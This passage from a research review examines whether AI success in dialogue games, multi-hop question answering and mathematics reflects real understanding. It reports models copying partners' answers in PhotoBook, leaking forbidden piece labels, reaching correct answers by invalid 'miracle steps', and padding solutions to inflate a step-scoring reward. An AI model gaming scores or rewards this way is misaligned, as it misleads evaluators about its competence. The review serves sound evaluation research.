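Later work on the game measured references less closely. Udagawa and Aizawa's 2021 version, which used moving dots, had no annotated referents, so they could not score references and instead trained versions of their model without certain information about the dots. In the first round, target selection accuracy fell from 76.4% to 56.3% without shade and to 58.4% without size, but only to 74.4% without position.

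They also removed the movement, leaving only the dots' final positions. People described movement in about a third of their messages, yet in self-play the model averaged 2.02 successful rounds without this information and 1.94 with it. With human partners, the version without movement did somewhat worse, averaging 0.79 successful rounds compared with 1.00. The model could evidently coordinate with a copy of itself without using much of what people talk about.

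Training first on the original game, including its annotated referents, raised first-round success in self-play with four shared dots from 39.4% to 46.8%. That training also gave the model thousands of extra dialogues, so the gain can't be attributed to the referents alone.

Chiu and colleagues designed their system to use the referents. GPT-4 translates each of the partner's messages into Python code. For "is there a small grey one below it?", the code tests which dots are small, grey and below the dots from the earlier turn. The system takes the most compact set that fits and updates its estimate of which dots the partner can see. It then asks the question that it estimates will reduce its uncertainty most, and ends the game once its estimated chance of success exceeds 80%. It can still misinterpret a message, but apart from yes-or-no answers, the partner's words affect its choice only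 through the dots that the code finds.

With human partners, this system won 68.8% of 96 games, compared with 55.6% of 117 games for Fried and colleagues' system. In self-play, it won 84.0%, compared with 63.5% for theirs. GPT-4, given two example dialogues but not the planner or the code, won 19.0%. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to agree to a dot without checking.

The researchers tested how well the system interprets messages by giving it messages it had written itself. It recovered the intended meaning 86.7% of the time, but these messages follow fixed templates and are more regular than human ones. In another test, the researchers took the first human message from each of 20 games and changed the examples in GPT-4's instructions. With five examples, the interpretations agreed with the original ones 99% of the time, so they were consistent but not necessarily correct.

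People also wrote much shorter messages to this system than to each other, with a median of four words instead of 14. Much of its information may therefore have come from short answers to its own questions. Its success shows that a system can win by planning around referents, but not how well it resolves the complicated descriptions people give each other.

Iseno and Higashinaka (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Common Ground Representations in Dialogue Systems*, had GPT-4 keep an explicit list of what it was sure the players shared. It won 18 of 30 self-play games with the list and 12 of 30 without it. A version that attached probabilities to the items won nine. With so few games, these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers measured only success and the number of turns, so the accuracy of the lists is unknown.

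None of these papers reports the per-dialogue correlation, and no later study of OneCommon appears to have repeated the calculation. Fried and colleagues tested their model on the annotated corpus, so researchers could compute the correlation for it, but they would have to allow for its higher success rate. At that rate, the 2020 model's gap of half a standard deviation in reference scores would give a correlation of 0.19 instead of 0.23.

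Newer data would allow the same check in a different game. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses 206 dialogues in which one person helps another assemble a puzzle. In 164 of them, the pair agreed that they had solved it. The annotation treats the piece the helper meant as the right answer, rather than the piece the partner placed, because the partner may have misunderstood.

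### Editing the words or the dots

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change its input, as Li and colleagues did in their study of map dialogues. With the real maps, Qwen3-VL-8B judged that the players meant the same landmark in 73% of cases. With landmarks from an unrelated pair of maps, that fell to 19%, so the model was using the maps. Reading more of the conversation improved its performance about half as much with the maps as with text alone. But replacing all the landmarks can't show whether the model used the particular one the players were discussing.

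OneCommon allows smaller changes, because a window is just 28 numbers. In their 2021 paper, Udagawa and Aizawa suggested changing features of the dots to see how a model's behaviour changes, but did not run this test there. An edit is useful only if it makes a model that tracks the referents choose a different dot from a model that uses a shortcut.

Suppose a player's window includes two dark dots. Dot 1 is the largest dot in view and has a small light dot just to its right. Dot 2 is medium-sized and has a small dark dot just above it. The player types, "I have a dark dot with a small light one just to its right". The partner replies, "I see it", and the player adds, "Let's pick the larger one". The player then chooses dot 1.

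A tracker gets this right by finding the pair and picking its larger member. A shortcut user can get it right by reading only the last message and picking the largest dot in the window. There are two ways to tell them apart:

| Version | Tracker's choice | Shortcut user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dot 1 | Dot 1 |
| Edited dialogue: the first message describes "a dark dot with a small dark one just above it" | Dot 2 | Dot 1 |
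| Edited view: the small light dot moves from the right of dot 1 to the right of dot 2 | Dot 2 | Dot 1 |

The first edit changes the decisive reference but not the dots. The second keeps every word but changes which dots fit the description. Neither changes dot 1 or dot 2 itself, so a preference for large or dark dots would not make the model switch.

An edit is much less informative if a model that doesn't track referents would also respond to it. If the players had agreed on "the black dot" and the researchers swapped its shade with another dot's, a model that always picks the darkest dot would follow the swap, just as a model that tracks referents would. Changing the last message to "Let's pick the smaller one" would also affect a model that reads only that message.

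Some models may change their choice after almost any edit, so researchers also need edits that should not affect a tracker's choice. They could enlarge an unmentioned dot until it is the largest in view. The tracker should still choose dot 1, while the shortcut user should switch to the enlarged dot. People should also answer the edited versions to confirm that the descriptions are still clear.

If the model doesn't switch to dot 2 when it should, its predicted referents can help explain why. If they have changed to the new pair, the model resolved the reference but didn't use it to choose. Otherwise, it may have failed to understand the new description or notice the moved dot. Researchers could count how many of a model's successes depended on the decisive reference by applying both edits to the dialogues it originally got right.

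## Success and understanding in other dialogue games

Researchers have compared success with other scores in many dialogue games, but few of these scores measure whether the players understood what each other's words referred to. Some measure how human the messages sound, how closely they match a picture, or how many words the players share. If such a score doesn't predict success, the model may have won without following the conversation, or winning may not require what the score measures.

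### Winning with repetitive questions

*GuessWhat?!* (2016) introduced a game in which players find an object in a photograph by asking yes-or-no questions, and proposed the success rate as an automatic way to evaluate them. In one test, the best system in *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) nearly matched people on this measure, finding the object in 83.3% of games compared with their 84.4%. But Shekhar and colleagues had already found in *Beyond task success* (2019) that the linguistic skills of two models with similar success rates "differ dramatically".

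Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, looked for the same pattern in two more games, MutualFriends and GuessWhich. In MutualFriends, partners compare private lists. In GuessWhich, a player starts with a caption, asks ten questions, and then has to pick the right picture out of 2,000. Testoni and Bernardi measured how far each model's language was from that of human players, combining measures such as word variety and how often the model repeated a question.

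This measure's correlation with success was below 0.15, using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings instead of raw values. The paper doesn't state whether the correlation is across models or individual dialogues. It is probably across dialogues, because the paper tests seven models and such a small coefficient is statistically significant only with about 170 data points or more.

Two GuessWhat?! models show how little winning depended on the language. One succeeded in 56.3% of games, and it repeated a question word for word in 96.5% of games. The other succeeded in 59.1% but repeated a question in only 36.8%. In MutualFriends, the model found the shared friend in 98% of games, compared with 82% for people, though its vocabulary was less varied than theirs.

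A repeated question wastes a turn, but a player can still use the answers to the other questions. A player can also find an object without the words a person would choose. In one game, a human player identified a sandwich by asking whether it had an orange toothpick in it. The model failed when given this human dialogue, but when it asked its own questions, it found the sandwich by asking whether the object was on the right. The model had each candidate's location, but the word "toothpick" was rare in its training data, so its less natural question worked better. However, a player who can't work out what a question or answer refers to can't use it to choose an object.

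In GuessWhat?!, one model's accuracy rose from 52.1% with its own dialogues to 60.6% with human ones. When Testoni and Bernardi kept the human questions but had a program answer them, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so most of the gain came from better questions. Language quality can therefore affect success even when the two are almost uncorrelated.

Testoni and Bernardi learned more about whether the models used the conversation from a simpler test, measuring success after each question. Success rose throughout the dialogue in GuessWhat?!, but in GuessWhich the model did about as well at the start as after ten questions. They suggest that the caption already contained most of what the model needed. Its success rate and the quality of its questions could not have shown that it was succeeding without the dialogue.

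### Scores and descriptions in PhotoBook

*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on PhotoBook, a game in which two players work out which photographs they both have. In each round, each player marks three pictures as "common" or "different". The pictures look alike, so a vague description may fit several.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each played 50 games with a copy of itself. People play five rounds, but the researchers stopped the models after three and compared their results with the first three rounds of human games. Two players who each mark three pictures per round can earn 18 points in three rounds, and random marks would earn about nine.

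| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |

People scored highest and used the fewest words, which they spread over many short turns. They also used fewer words in later rounds, when they could refer back to pictures they had already discussed. GPT-4.1 scored closest to people, but GPT-4o-mini's dialogues were the most like people's overall.

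Imai and colleagues also checked whether players did better when their descriptions matched the pictures more closely. They measured the match with CLIPScore, a similarity score from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. High and low scores appeared at every level of success. People had the lowest scores, and their scores fell from round to round while their results improved.

This makes CLIPScore a poor test of whether players track what they are talking about. A phrase like "the one from before" can be clear to a partner who remembers the last round, but it describes nothing CLIP can match to the picture. If we used CLIPScore to measure tracking, people would seem to lose track of the pictures as they got better at the game. So even though CLIPScore doesn't predict success, this doesn't show that the models won without knowing which pictures they were discussing.

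A description can also match the right picture well without distinguishing it from the others. For this reason, Imai and colleagues calculated a second score:

contrastive score = similarity to the target − average similarity to the other pictures

If a description has a similarity of 31 to the target and 30 and 32 to two other pictures, its contrastive score is zero, because it fits the target no better than it fits the other two on average. This score is closer to a test of reference than the ordinary CLIPScore, but only the ordinary CLIPScore was compared with success. The software also found only 55% of the descriptions in a check of 50 rounds.

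CLIP can also fail on a description that people understand. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP on the first messages that human players had written about 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from the same seven pieces. The two versions picked the right figure 18% and 26% of the time, compared with about 77% to 80% for people and 8% for random guessing. CLIP probably does better on photographs like those in its training data, but a low score may still reflect CLIP's limitations rather than an unclear description.

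### Copying the partner's answers

The PhotoBook results include better evidence of success without tracking what is being talked about. In 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined, both players happened to have the same sequence of correct marks, so a player could get everything right by copying the partner.

Suppose one player correctly answers "common, different, common" and the partner copies these answers. The partner earns three points if their own correct answers are the same, but only one if they are "different, common, common". A player who has worked out which pictures are shared should do about equally well in both cases.

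GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more per round when the correct answers matched, and the other two models also did noticeably better. Imai and colleagues give the difference for people as 0.06 in one place and 0.08 in another. Such a small difference suggests that the rounds with matching answers were not much easier in themselves.

The figures imply that GPT-4.1 earned about 5.7 of the six points per round when the answers matched and 4.6 when they didn't. At the lower rate, it would have scored 13.8 in a full game instead of 15.0. Copying therefore seems to account for much of its lead over the other models, though it probably raised their scores too. The comparison can't show which correct answers GPT-4.1 copied.

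The difference fell to 0.26 points when the researchers changed the prompt. They told players not to reveal their guesses and explained that one player's Image 1 might be the other's Image 3, which the original prompt had not mentioned. Some of the copying may therefore have come from players treating the image numbers as shared. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which one reduced the difference.

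### Long descriptions that identify the right piece

A model can also play very differently from people and still identify what its partner is describing. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game with 20 coloured tangram pieces. One player describes the target piece, and the other has to find it. The players swap roles after each correct guess. The researchers set GPT-5 to high reasoning effort and compared its 45 pairs with 42 human pairs from an earlier study.

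The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds and people in 99.8%. The second time a piece came up, people shortened their descriptions from an average of 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 went only from 72 to 69. People might settle on a name like "the batman", but GPT-5 kept producing descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

Psychologists call a temporary agreement between partners on what to call something a conceptual pact. To test whether GPT-5 formed such pacts, Wang and colleagues compared real partners with artificial pairs made from players who had never spoken to each other:

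1. They took a round from one pair, for example its fifth, and noted which piece the players were discussing.
2. They searched another pair's session for a round about the same piece at nearly the same point, at most two rounds earlier or later. For people, it was enough for the pieces to have the same outline.
3. They preferred rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome. When several rounds qualified, they gave each a mismatch score and chose the lowest.
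4. They repeated this for the rest of the first pair's rounds, then treated the matched rounds as a conversation between a player from each pair.
5. They measured how often these artificial partners used the same words and compared the result with real partners.

Under the strictest settings, a round one place away with the same number of turns has a mismatch of 1.5. A round in the same place with one extra turn has a mismatch of 2, so the method chooses the round one place away. When choosing which two pairs to combine, however, it uses the highest total mismatch score. This favours pairs with many matching rounds, but it can favour worse matches.

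The artificial pairs discuss the same pieces at similar stages but have no shared history. If real partners agree on their own names for the pieces, they should share more wording than the artificial ones. For people, about one in five turns with a real partner contained wording that both players used, and the odds of this were almost seven times those with an artificial partner. For GPT-5, 97.9% of turns with real partners contained shared wording, compared with 98.2% with artificial ones.

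This comparison could show little difference for GPT-5 because its turns were long, averaging about 59 tokens (words and parts of words) compared with seven for people. Two long descriptions of the same piece will almost always share some wording, especially when the same model wrote both. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording a pair used over time, showed a modest difference between real and artificial GPT-5 pairs in the middle rounds. GPT-5 may therefore have formed a few weak agreements that the first measure missed.

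Even if GPT-5 formed no agreed short names for the pieces, it still succeeded by identifying them. A random guess would be right only 5% of the time, and the description was the second player's only obvious way to find the right piece. Players have to work out which piece a description refers to, but they don't have to agree on a short name for it. GPT-5 was less efficient than people, but it didn't succeed for the wrong reason.

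The failures support this interpretation. Each piece had a two-letter label that players were not allowed to mention, and a session ended as soon as a player mentioned one. All 45 sessions ended this way, and 45 of the 905 rounds were unsuccessful, so most or all of the failures probably came from players mentioning a label rather than misidentifying a piece. This also helps explain why Wang and colleagues found more failures late in a session, since breaking the rule always ended it.

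A player who receives the label can find the piece without understanding the description. Wang and colleagues rejected GPT-4o for their main experiment because it often revealed the label in difficult rounds. If they had counted those rounds as successes, GPT-4o would have looked much better at describing pieces than it was.

Results also vary greatly between models and versions of the game. In *PARLEY* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents succeeded in only 34 of 100 conversations about tangrams.

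### Describing baskets to people and models

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people with people, people with GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 with itself. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to arrange the same baskets on another screen that also showed some extra ones. The 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply quickly.

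| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points |

The change of −1.1 points was not statistically significant. Human pairs started below the GPT-5.2 pairs but overtook them, and used fewer words as they went on. When GPT-5.2 directed, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or switched to the wrong basket, which partly explains why its human partners did worse in later rounds.

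In one GPT-5.2 game, the target was a rectangular picnic basket with an open lid, but the director described a dark oval basket with a pale band. The matcher repeated the wrong description and still placed the picnic basket correctly. Zeng and colleagues couldn't explain this. It happened in the last of the 12 positions, so the matcher may have chosen from the baskets that were left, although the extra baskets would have made this harder.

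This success didn't come from resolving the reference, and the final score alone would not have shown this. Zeng and colleagues have published all 356 dialogues, so researchers could count such cases by recording which basket each description fits and comparing it with the basket the matcher placed.

The drop in accuracy between copies of GPT-5.2 may come partly from turning off its reasoning. In small follow-up tests with reasoning turned on, the pairs scored between 83% and 100% in every round, with no steady decline. Zeng and colleagues note that accuracy didn't rise steadily either, and see no evidence that the pairs were building common ground. But these pairs were usually within one basket of a perfect score, so they had little room to improve. The researchers also ran each condition at most twice, too few times to rule out a small trend in either direction.

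Pairs of different models often did poorly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 placed only 25% of the baskets correctly in the first round, and 33% with the roles reversed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro started at 83% or 92%, depending on their roles, but fell to 50% by the fourth round. A high score between copies of one model therefore doesn't show that its descriptions would work with a different model.

### Combining two views of the same space

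Some newer games score both whether the players recognise the same objects and whether they solve the larger problem. In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different views of the same computer-generated room. After up to ten exchanges, one copy answered a question about the room.

With reasoning turned on, Gemini 3 Pro was 92% accurate at identifying which object both players could see, but 46% accurate at working out the direction of an object that only its partner could see. It did about as well as random guessing (50%) at judging whether a map of the room was correct, while people got 94% right.

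Because the players had a separate conversation for each question, these scores can't show whether recognising the shared objects helped the model answer a particular question. The model answered about half of the map questions correctly even though it showed almost no ability to judge the maps, so many of its correct answers were probably luck.

The researchers also examined 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's conversations that ended in a wrong answer. Of the mistakes they found, 46% were failures to match objects between the two views, such as treating two different chairs as the same one. They did not analyze conversations that ended in a correct answer this way, so their results don't show how often the players succeeded while talking about different objects.

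Such a count should also record whether the players corrected their mistakes. Among conversations that went wrong at some point, people recovered in 79% and Gemini 3 Pro in 28%, as judged by another model from the transcripts. If players confuse two chairs, notice the mistake and then answer correctly, they have succeeded by tracking the objects, but an average over all their references would still count the early confusion against them.

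Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, studied two simulated household robots that start in different rooms and have to move or clean objects together. They counted a robot as knowing about anything it had seen or its partner had mentioned. They measured the overlap in the robots' knowledge by dividing the number of things both knew about by the number at least one knew about. If one robot knows about a cup, a book and a lamp, and the other knows about the book, the lamp and a plate, the overlap is two out of four, or 0.5.

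The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. In some versions, sending a message used up a turn in which the robot could have acted.

| Messages | Success (%) | Overlap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| Use up a turn | 52.9 | 0.51 |
| Use up a turn, encouraged | 47.1 | 0.57 |
| Free | 41.2 | 0.61 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2 | 0.63 |

The robots did best when they couldn't talk. Messages made them much less likely to attempt the same action at the same time, but the robots often mentioned things that neither had seen. When messages used up a turn, 337 of the 511 mentions the researchers counted were of such things.

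Among the four versions with messages, success fell as overlap rose. This doesn't show that shared knowledge made the robots fail, because the figures are averages over many tasks and the measure counts every object in the house equally, whether or not the task involves it. The software also recognised an object only when a message contained its exact identifier, such as "picture_frame_0". With free messages, it found about 15% of the references that a language model found, so the higher overlap in those versions may partly reflect missed references to things that didn't exist.

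Identifiers also make the robots' task easier than the dot game. A robot that receives "picture_frame_0" can look up the object without working out what a description refers to. *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) includes such identifiers among the shortcuts that let robots coordinate without demonstrating spatial understanding. To test whether the robots can resolve references, researchers would have to make them describe objects instead of sending identifiers.

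## The same check in question answering and mathematics

The test that Udagawa and Aizawa ran on the dot game works for any task with steps that can be scored. Researchers divide the task into steps, score both the steps and the final answer for each item, and count how often each combination of scores occurs. A step can be a referring expression, a small question inside a larger one, or a line in a mathematical solution.

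### Counting correct answers with a failed step

If the step and the answer each get a yes-or-no score, every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step right | *a* | *b* |
| Step wrong | *c* | *d* |

The share of correct answers with a failed step is *c* / (*a* + *c*). For the dot model, this share couldn't be calculated from the correlation of 0.23.

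Two invented models show how the share differs from a correlation. Each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Both right | Only answer right | Only step right | Both wrong | Correct answers with a failed step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 20% | 0 |
| Model B | 56 | 14 | 0 | 30 | 20% | 0.74 |

Models A and B both fail the step in 20% of their correct answers. Model A also fails it in 20% of its wrong answers, so nothing suggests that its answers depend on the step, while Model B fails it in all of its wrong answers.

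The share is better for judging how many of a model's successes to trust, while the correlation is better for judging whether the step and the answer go together at all. The correlation also works with graded scores, such as the percentage of references a model resolves. Anyone who reports the share should also report the same figure for wrong answers, because that figure distinguishes Model A from Model B.

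The share also depends on the number of steps. If each step had an independent 2% chance of error, 4% of two-step solutions and 33% of 20-step solutions would contain at least one error.

### Questions with two parts

HotpotQA is a set of about 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, many of which require a model to combine two passages. In one, the model must give the year in which Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as an ex-detective from New York. One passage identifies the film as *End of Days*, and according to the other, the band released a song on its soundtrack in 1999. The model receives these two passages mixed with eight others.

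*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) tested whether models that answered such questions could also answer their parts. A neural network predicted where to split each question, and hand-written rules turned the pieces into two sub-questions. The answer to the first is the link between the passages, here the film. The second includes that link, and its answer is the final answer, here the year. Human annotators corrected the sub-questions and removed any original question that didn't need both steps, leaving 1,000 examples.

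Three leading models of the time answered each question and its two parts separately. In the example above, the model correctly answered "1999" but wrongly named the film as *True Lies*. The table gives the share of answers for which the model missed at least one part. Exact match requires the same wording as the answer key, while partial match also accepts close variants, such as a film title without the word "film" after it.

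| Model | Correct answers, exact match | Correct answers, partial match | Wrong answers, partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60% | 49% | 85% |
| DecompRC | 50% | 38% | 83% |
| CogQA | 50% | 39% | 86% |

Under partial match, the correlation between answering the whole question and answering both parts ranges from 0.34 to 0.45. Part of this correlation arises because the second part has the same answer as the whole question. Yet the models got the second part wrong in 14% to 26% of the cases where they answered the whole question correctly, which is odd because the second part is the same question with the film's name filled in. Tang and colleagues found that the words in the second part often resembled the words around the answer in the passage. They conclude that the models had learned to match words, for example by looking for a year near "Guns N' Roses".

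Looking for that year could also be a reasonable way to answer. If only one of the ten passages mentions Guns N' Roses, a reader can find the year without knowing which film the question means. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (Malon and Bai, 2020) cites a finding by Min and colleagues that only 27% of HotpotQA questions required more than one step in this setting, partly because the other passages were weak alternatives. Malon and Bai also tested a program trained on one-step questions by giving it the original question and only the passage containing the answer. It gave exactly the right answer 27.6% of the time.

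Tang and colleagues' annotators removed one-step questions, but they saw only the two relevant passages, so they couldn't tell whether the other eight passages offered a plausible wrong answer. Some of the failures in the table may therefore come from models that took a legitimate shorter route.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, largely prevented this by taking the same 1,000 questions and discarding any that their models could answer with one of the two relevant passages missing. They tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In English, it missed at least one part of the question in 12% of its correct answers: only the first in 7%, only the second in 2% and both in 3%. This is far below the 2020 figures, but Gemma received only the two relevant passages, so its task was easier.

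The failures were more common when the passages and the question were in different languages. For questions in Chinese, the model missed only the first part in 33% of its correct answers.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether Gemma had used the first passage in these cases by removing pieces of the text and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The first passage accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and often for a larger share than when Gemma had answered both parts correctly. Gemma was evidently using a passage that it couldn't answer a direct question about, so a missed sub-question doesn't prove that a model skipped the step.

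Conversely, in 14% of its wrong answers to English questions with English passages, Gemma had both parts right but did not combine them.

For longer chains, *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 expert-reviewed questions, each divided into four sub-questions with their own answers. But a model that answers a sub-question correctly shows only that it can do that step when asked. In mathematics, models usually write out their solutions, so researchers can check the steps that accompany the answer.

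### Correct answers with invalid solutions

Most mathematics benchmarks ignore those steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that even FrontierMath, which contains hundreds of research-level problems, grades only the final answer, usually a single value.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the models' solutions. They call a correct answer with an invalid solution a false positive. They tested three general Llama models and three Qwen models trained for mathematics, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems; AIME, a harder American competition; and Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad problems.

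The reviewers looked for missing essential steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. In one AIME solution, Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

Every solution-generation method the researchers tried produced false positives, and these made up a larger share of correct answers on harder problems. On AIME, the largest Llama model had a higher false-positive rate than the smallest Qwen model, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

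A simple model from Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, helps explain the effect of difficulty. Let *α* be the probability that a model reasons validly, and *ε* the probability that invalid reasoning still gives the correct answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then:

P(correct answer) = *α* + *ε*(1 − *α*)

It follows that the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning is:

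*ε*(1 − *α*) / [*α* + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

Suppose *ε* is 5%. If the model reasons validly on 80% of problems, only 1% of its correct answers are false positives. That share rises to 17% if it reasons validly on 20% of problems, and to 49% if it does so on 5%. The share is higher on harder problems because the model produces fewer valid solutions while *ε* stays the same. Ye and colleagues also estimated the share for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any further training. They used the language model Claude to check a sample of 2,000 solutions, and it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with a correct answer.

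Wang and colleagues had models write up to 256 solutions to each problem and used a second model to pick the best. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions, whether they counted all correct answers or only valid solutions, but the gap between the two measures remained.

The gap was larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of *N* attempts gives the correct answer. A model with a 1% chance per attempt of reaching the correct answer by invalid reasoning has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 score can therefore include many problems that the model never solved validly.

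### Harmless slips and miracle steps

A solution can contain an error and still reach its answer for the right reason. One problem in Wang and colleagues' paper is to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of twenty-four 24s. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used only four 24s, but its solution relies on the fact that 24 raised to any even power ends in 6, which gives the correct last digit for either tower. The paper still lists this as a false positive.

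Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such errors into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They examined solutions from a version of Qwen3-4B that had been rewarded only for correct answers.

| Type of error | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
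| Generalising from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then states a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct *x* = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The 15 errors that don't affect the answer (11%) are mostly harmless. In the 21 cases with miracle steps (16%), the written working could not have produced the answer. The other 95 cases are in between. Their steps lead to the answer, but the argument has a gap or uses a method that would fail on another problem. These cases don't all deserve the same weight, because forgetting to check that *x* isn't zero is much less serious than cancelling digits.

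If the working didn't produce the answer, the model must have found it some other way. Mang and colleagues collected the model's 64 most likely answers when it gave no working. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time for problems on which the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other types of error. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers during its original training, but note that this evidence is only correlational.

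They also tested stronger models on 32 problems that the small model had solved only through invalid reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was invalid for 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's for 11 of 26 and o4-mini's for 12 of 25. These rates are probably higher than the models' usual ones, because the researchers chose problems where invalid reasoning can easily lead to a correct answer.

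### Rewarding sound steps

To reduce these errors, Mang and colleagues changed the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, with points for steps such as checking conditions and linking each step to the next. A smaller model learned to use these schemes to score whole solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with these scores and another with a reward for correct answers only.

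| Result | Answer reward | Marking-scheme reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a correct answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with a valid solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

With the answer reward, 54% of the problems that the model appeared to solve had no valid solution in any of the 1,024 attempts, compared with 25% with the marking-scheme reward. Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, probably because the model wrote longer solutions, which gave it more chances for error. A single count of all flawed solutions would therefore hide part of the improvement.

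Gemini wrote the marking schemes, scored the examples used to train the smaller model, and judged which final solutions were valid. The smaller model could therefore have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly, even if they are invalid. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with those of human experts and found close agreement, with no sign that Gemini favoured the model trained with the marking schemes.

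Rewarding step scores can also lower accuracy. When Ye and colleagues added the scores of an existing step-checking model to the usual reward for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its step score. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% with the answer reward alone.

They had more success using the step scores only to select training examples. Their method keeps correct solutions whose steps score well. One version also keeps incorrect solutions whose steps score badly, and it raised accuracy to 51.7%. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of the correct answers after training with the filter and in 8% after training with the answer reward alone. Both rates are far below the 26% before training, so the answer reward alone seems to have removed most of the flawed solutions. However, the solutions Claude checked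 before and after training may have come from different problems.

### Written steps and the computation behind them

These studies check the written solution, but a model also does much computation that it never writes down. It may write a wrong step even though the computation behind its answer was right, or write a correct step that has no influence on the answer.

Researchers can test whether a written step influences a model's answer by changing that step. Nadgir and colleagues replaced the current equation in a model's working with one from another problem. The model that had learned to write out every equation tended to ignore the earlier working and solve the new equation, so its answer depended on the written equation. Models that wrote equations less often were less likely to do this.

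Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's influence without editing the text. They cut a solution off after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. A step matters if it makes the model much more or less likely to reach its original answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences look equally important to a reader. The first, about a possible error in the problem setup, had no effect. A later one, about whether the error was in the coordinates of point A, raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

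Such steps were rare. In solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with its extended reasoning turned off, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then trained other models to find these steps from the text. When the solution ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that these models ranked in the top 0.5% actually mattered. When it ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% did. The text was therefore a poor guide to which steps mattered in solutions with correct answers, which are the ones this check is about.

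The measured effect has its own limitation, which is that it can be zero even for a step the solution needs. Suppose a model always works out 12 × 7 correctly on its way to an answer. Cutting the solution off just before that line makes no difference, because the model will write the line again. A zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the step.

Newer systems can also produce images as steps, for example by drawing an extra line on a geometry diagram. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use these images. The model requests an edit to a picture, a separate program makes the edit, and the model continues with the new picture. In one version the model requested edits but received no new picture, and in another it received a plausible but misleading one. The table gives accuracy on 1,200 problems.

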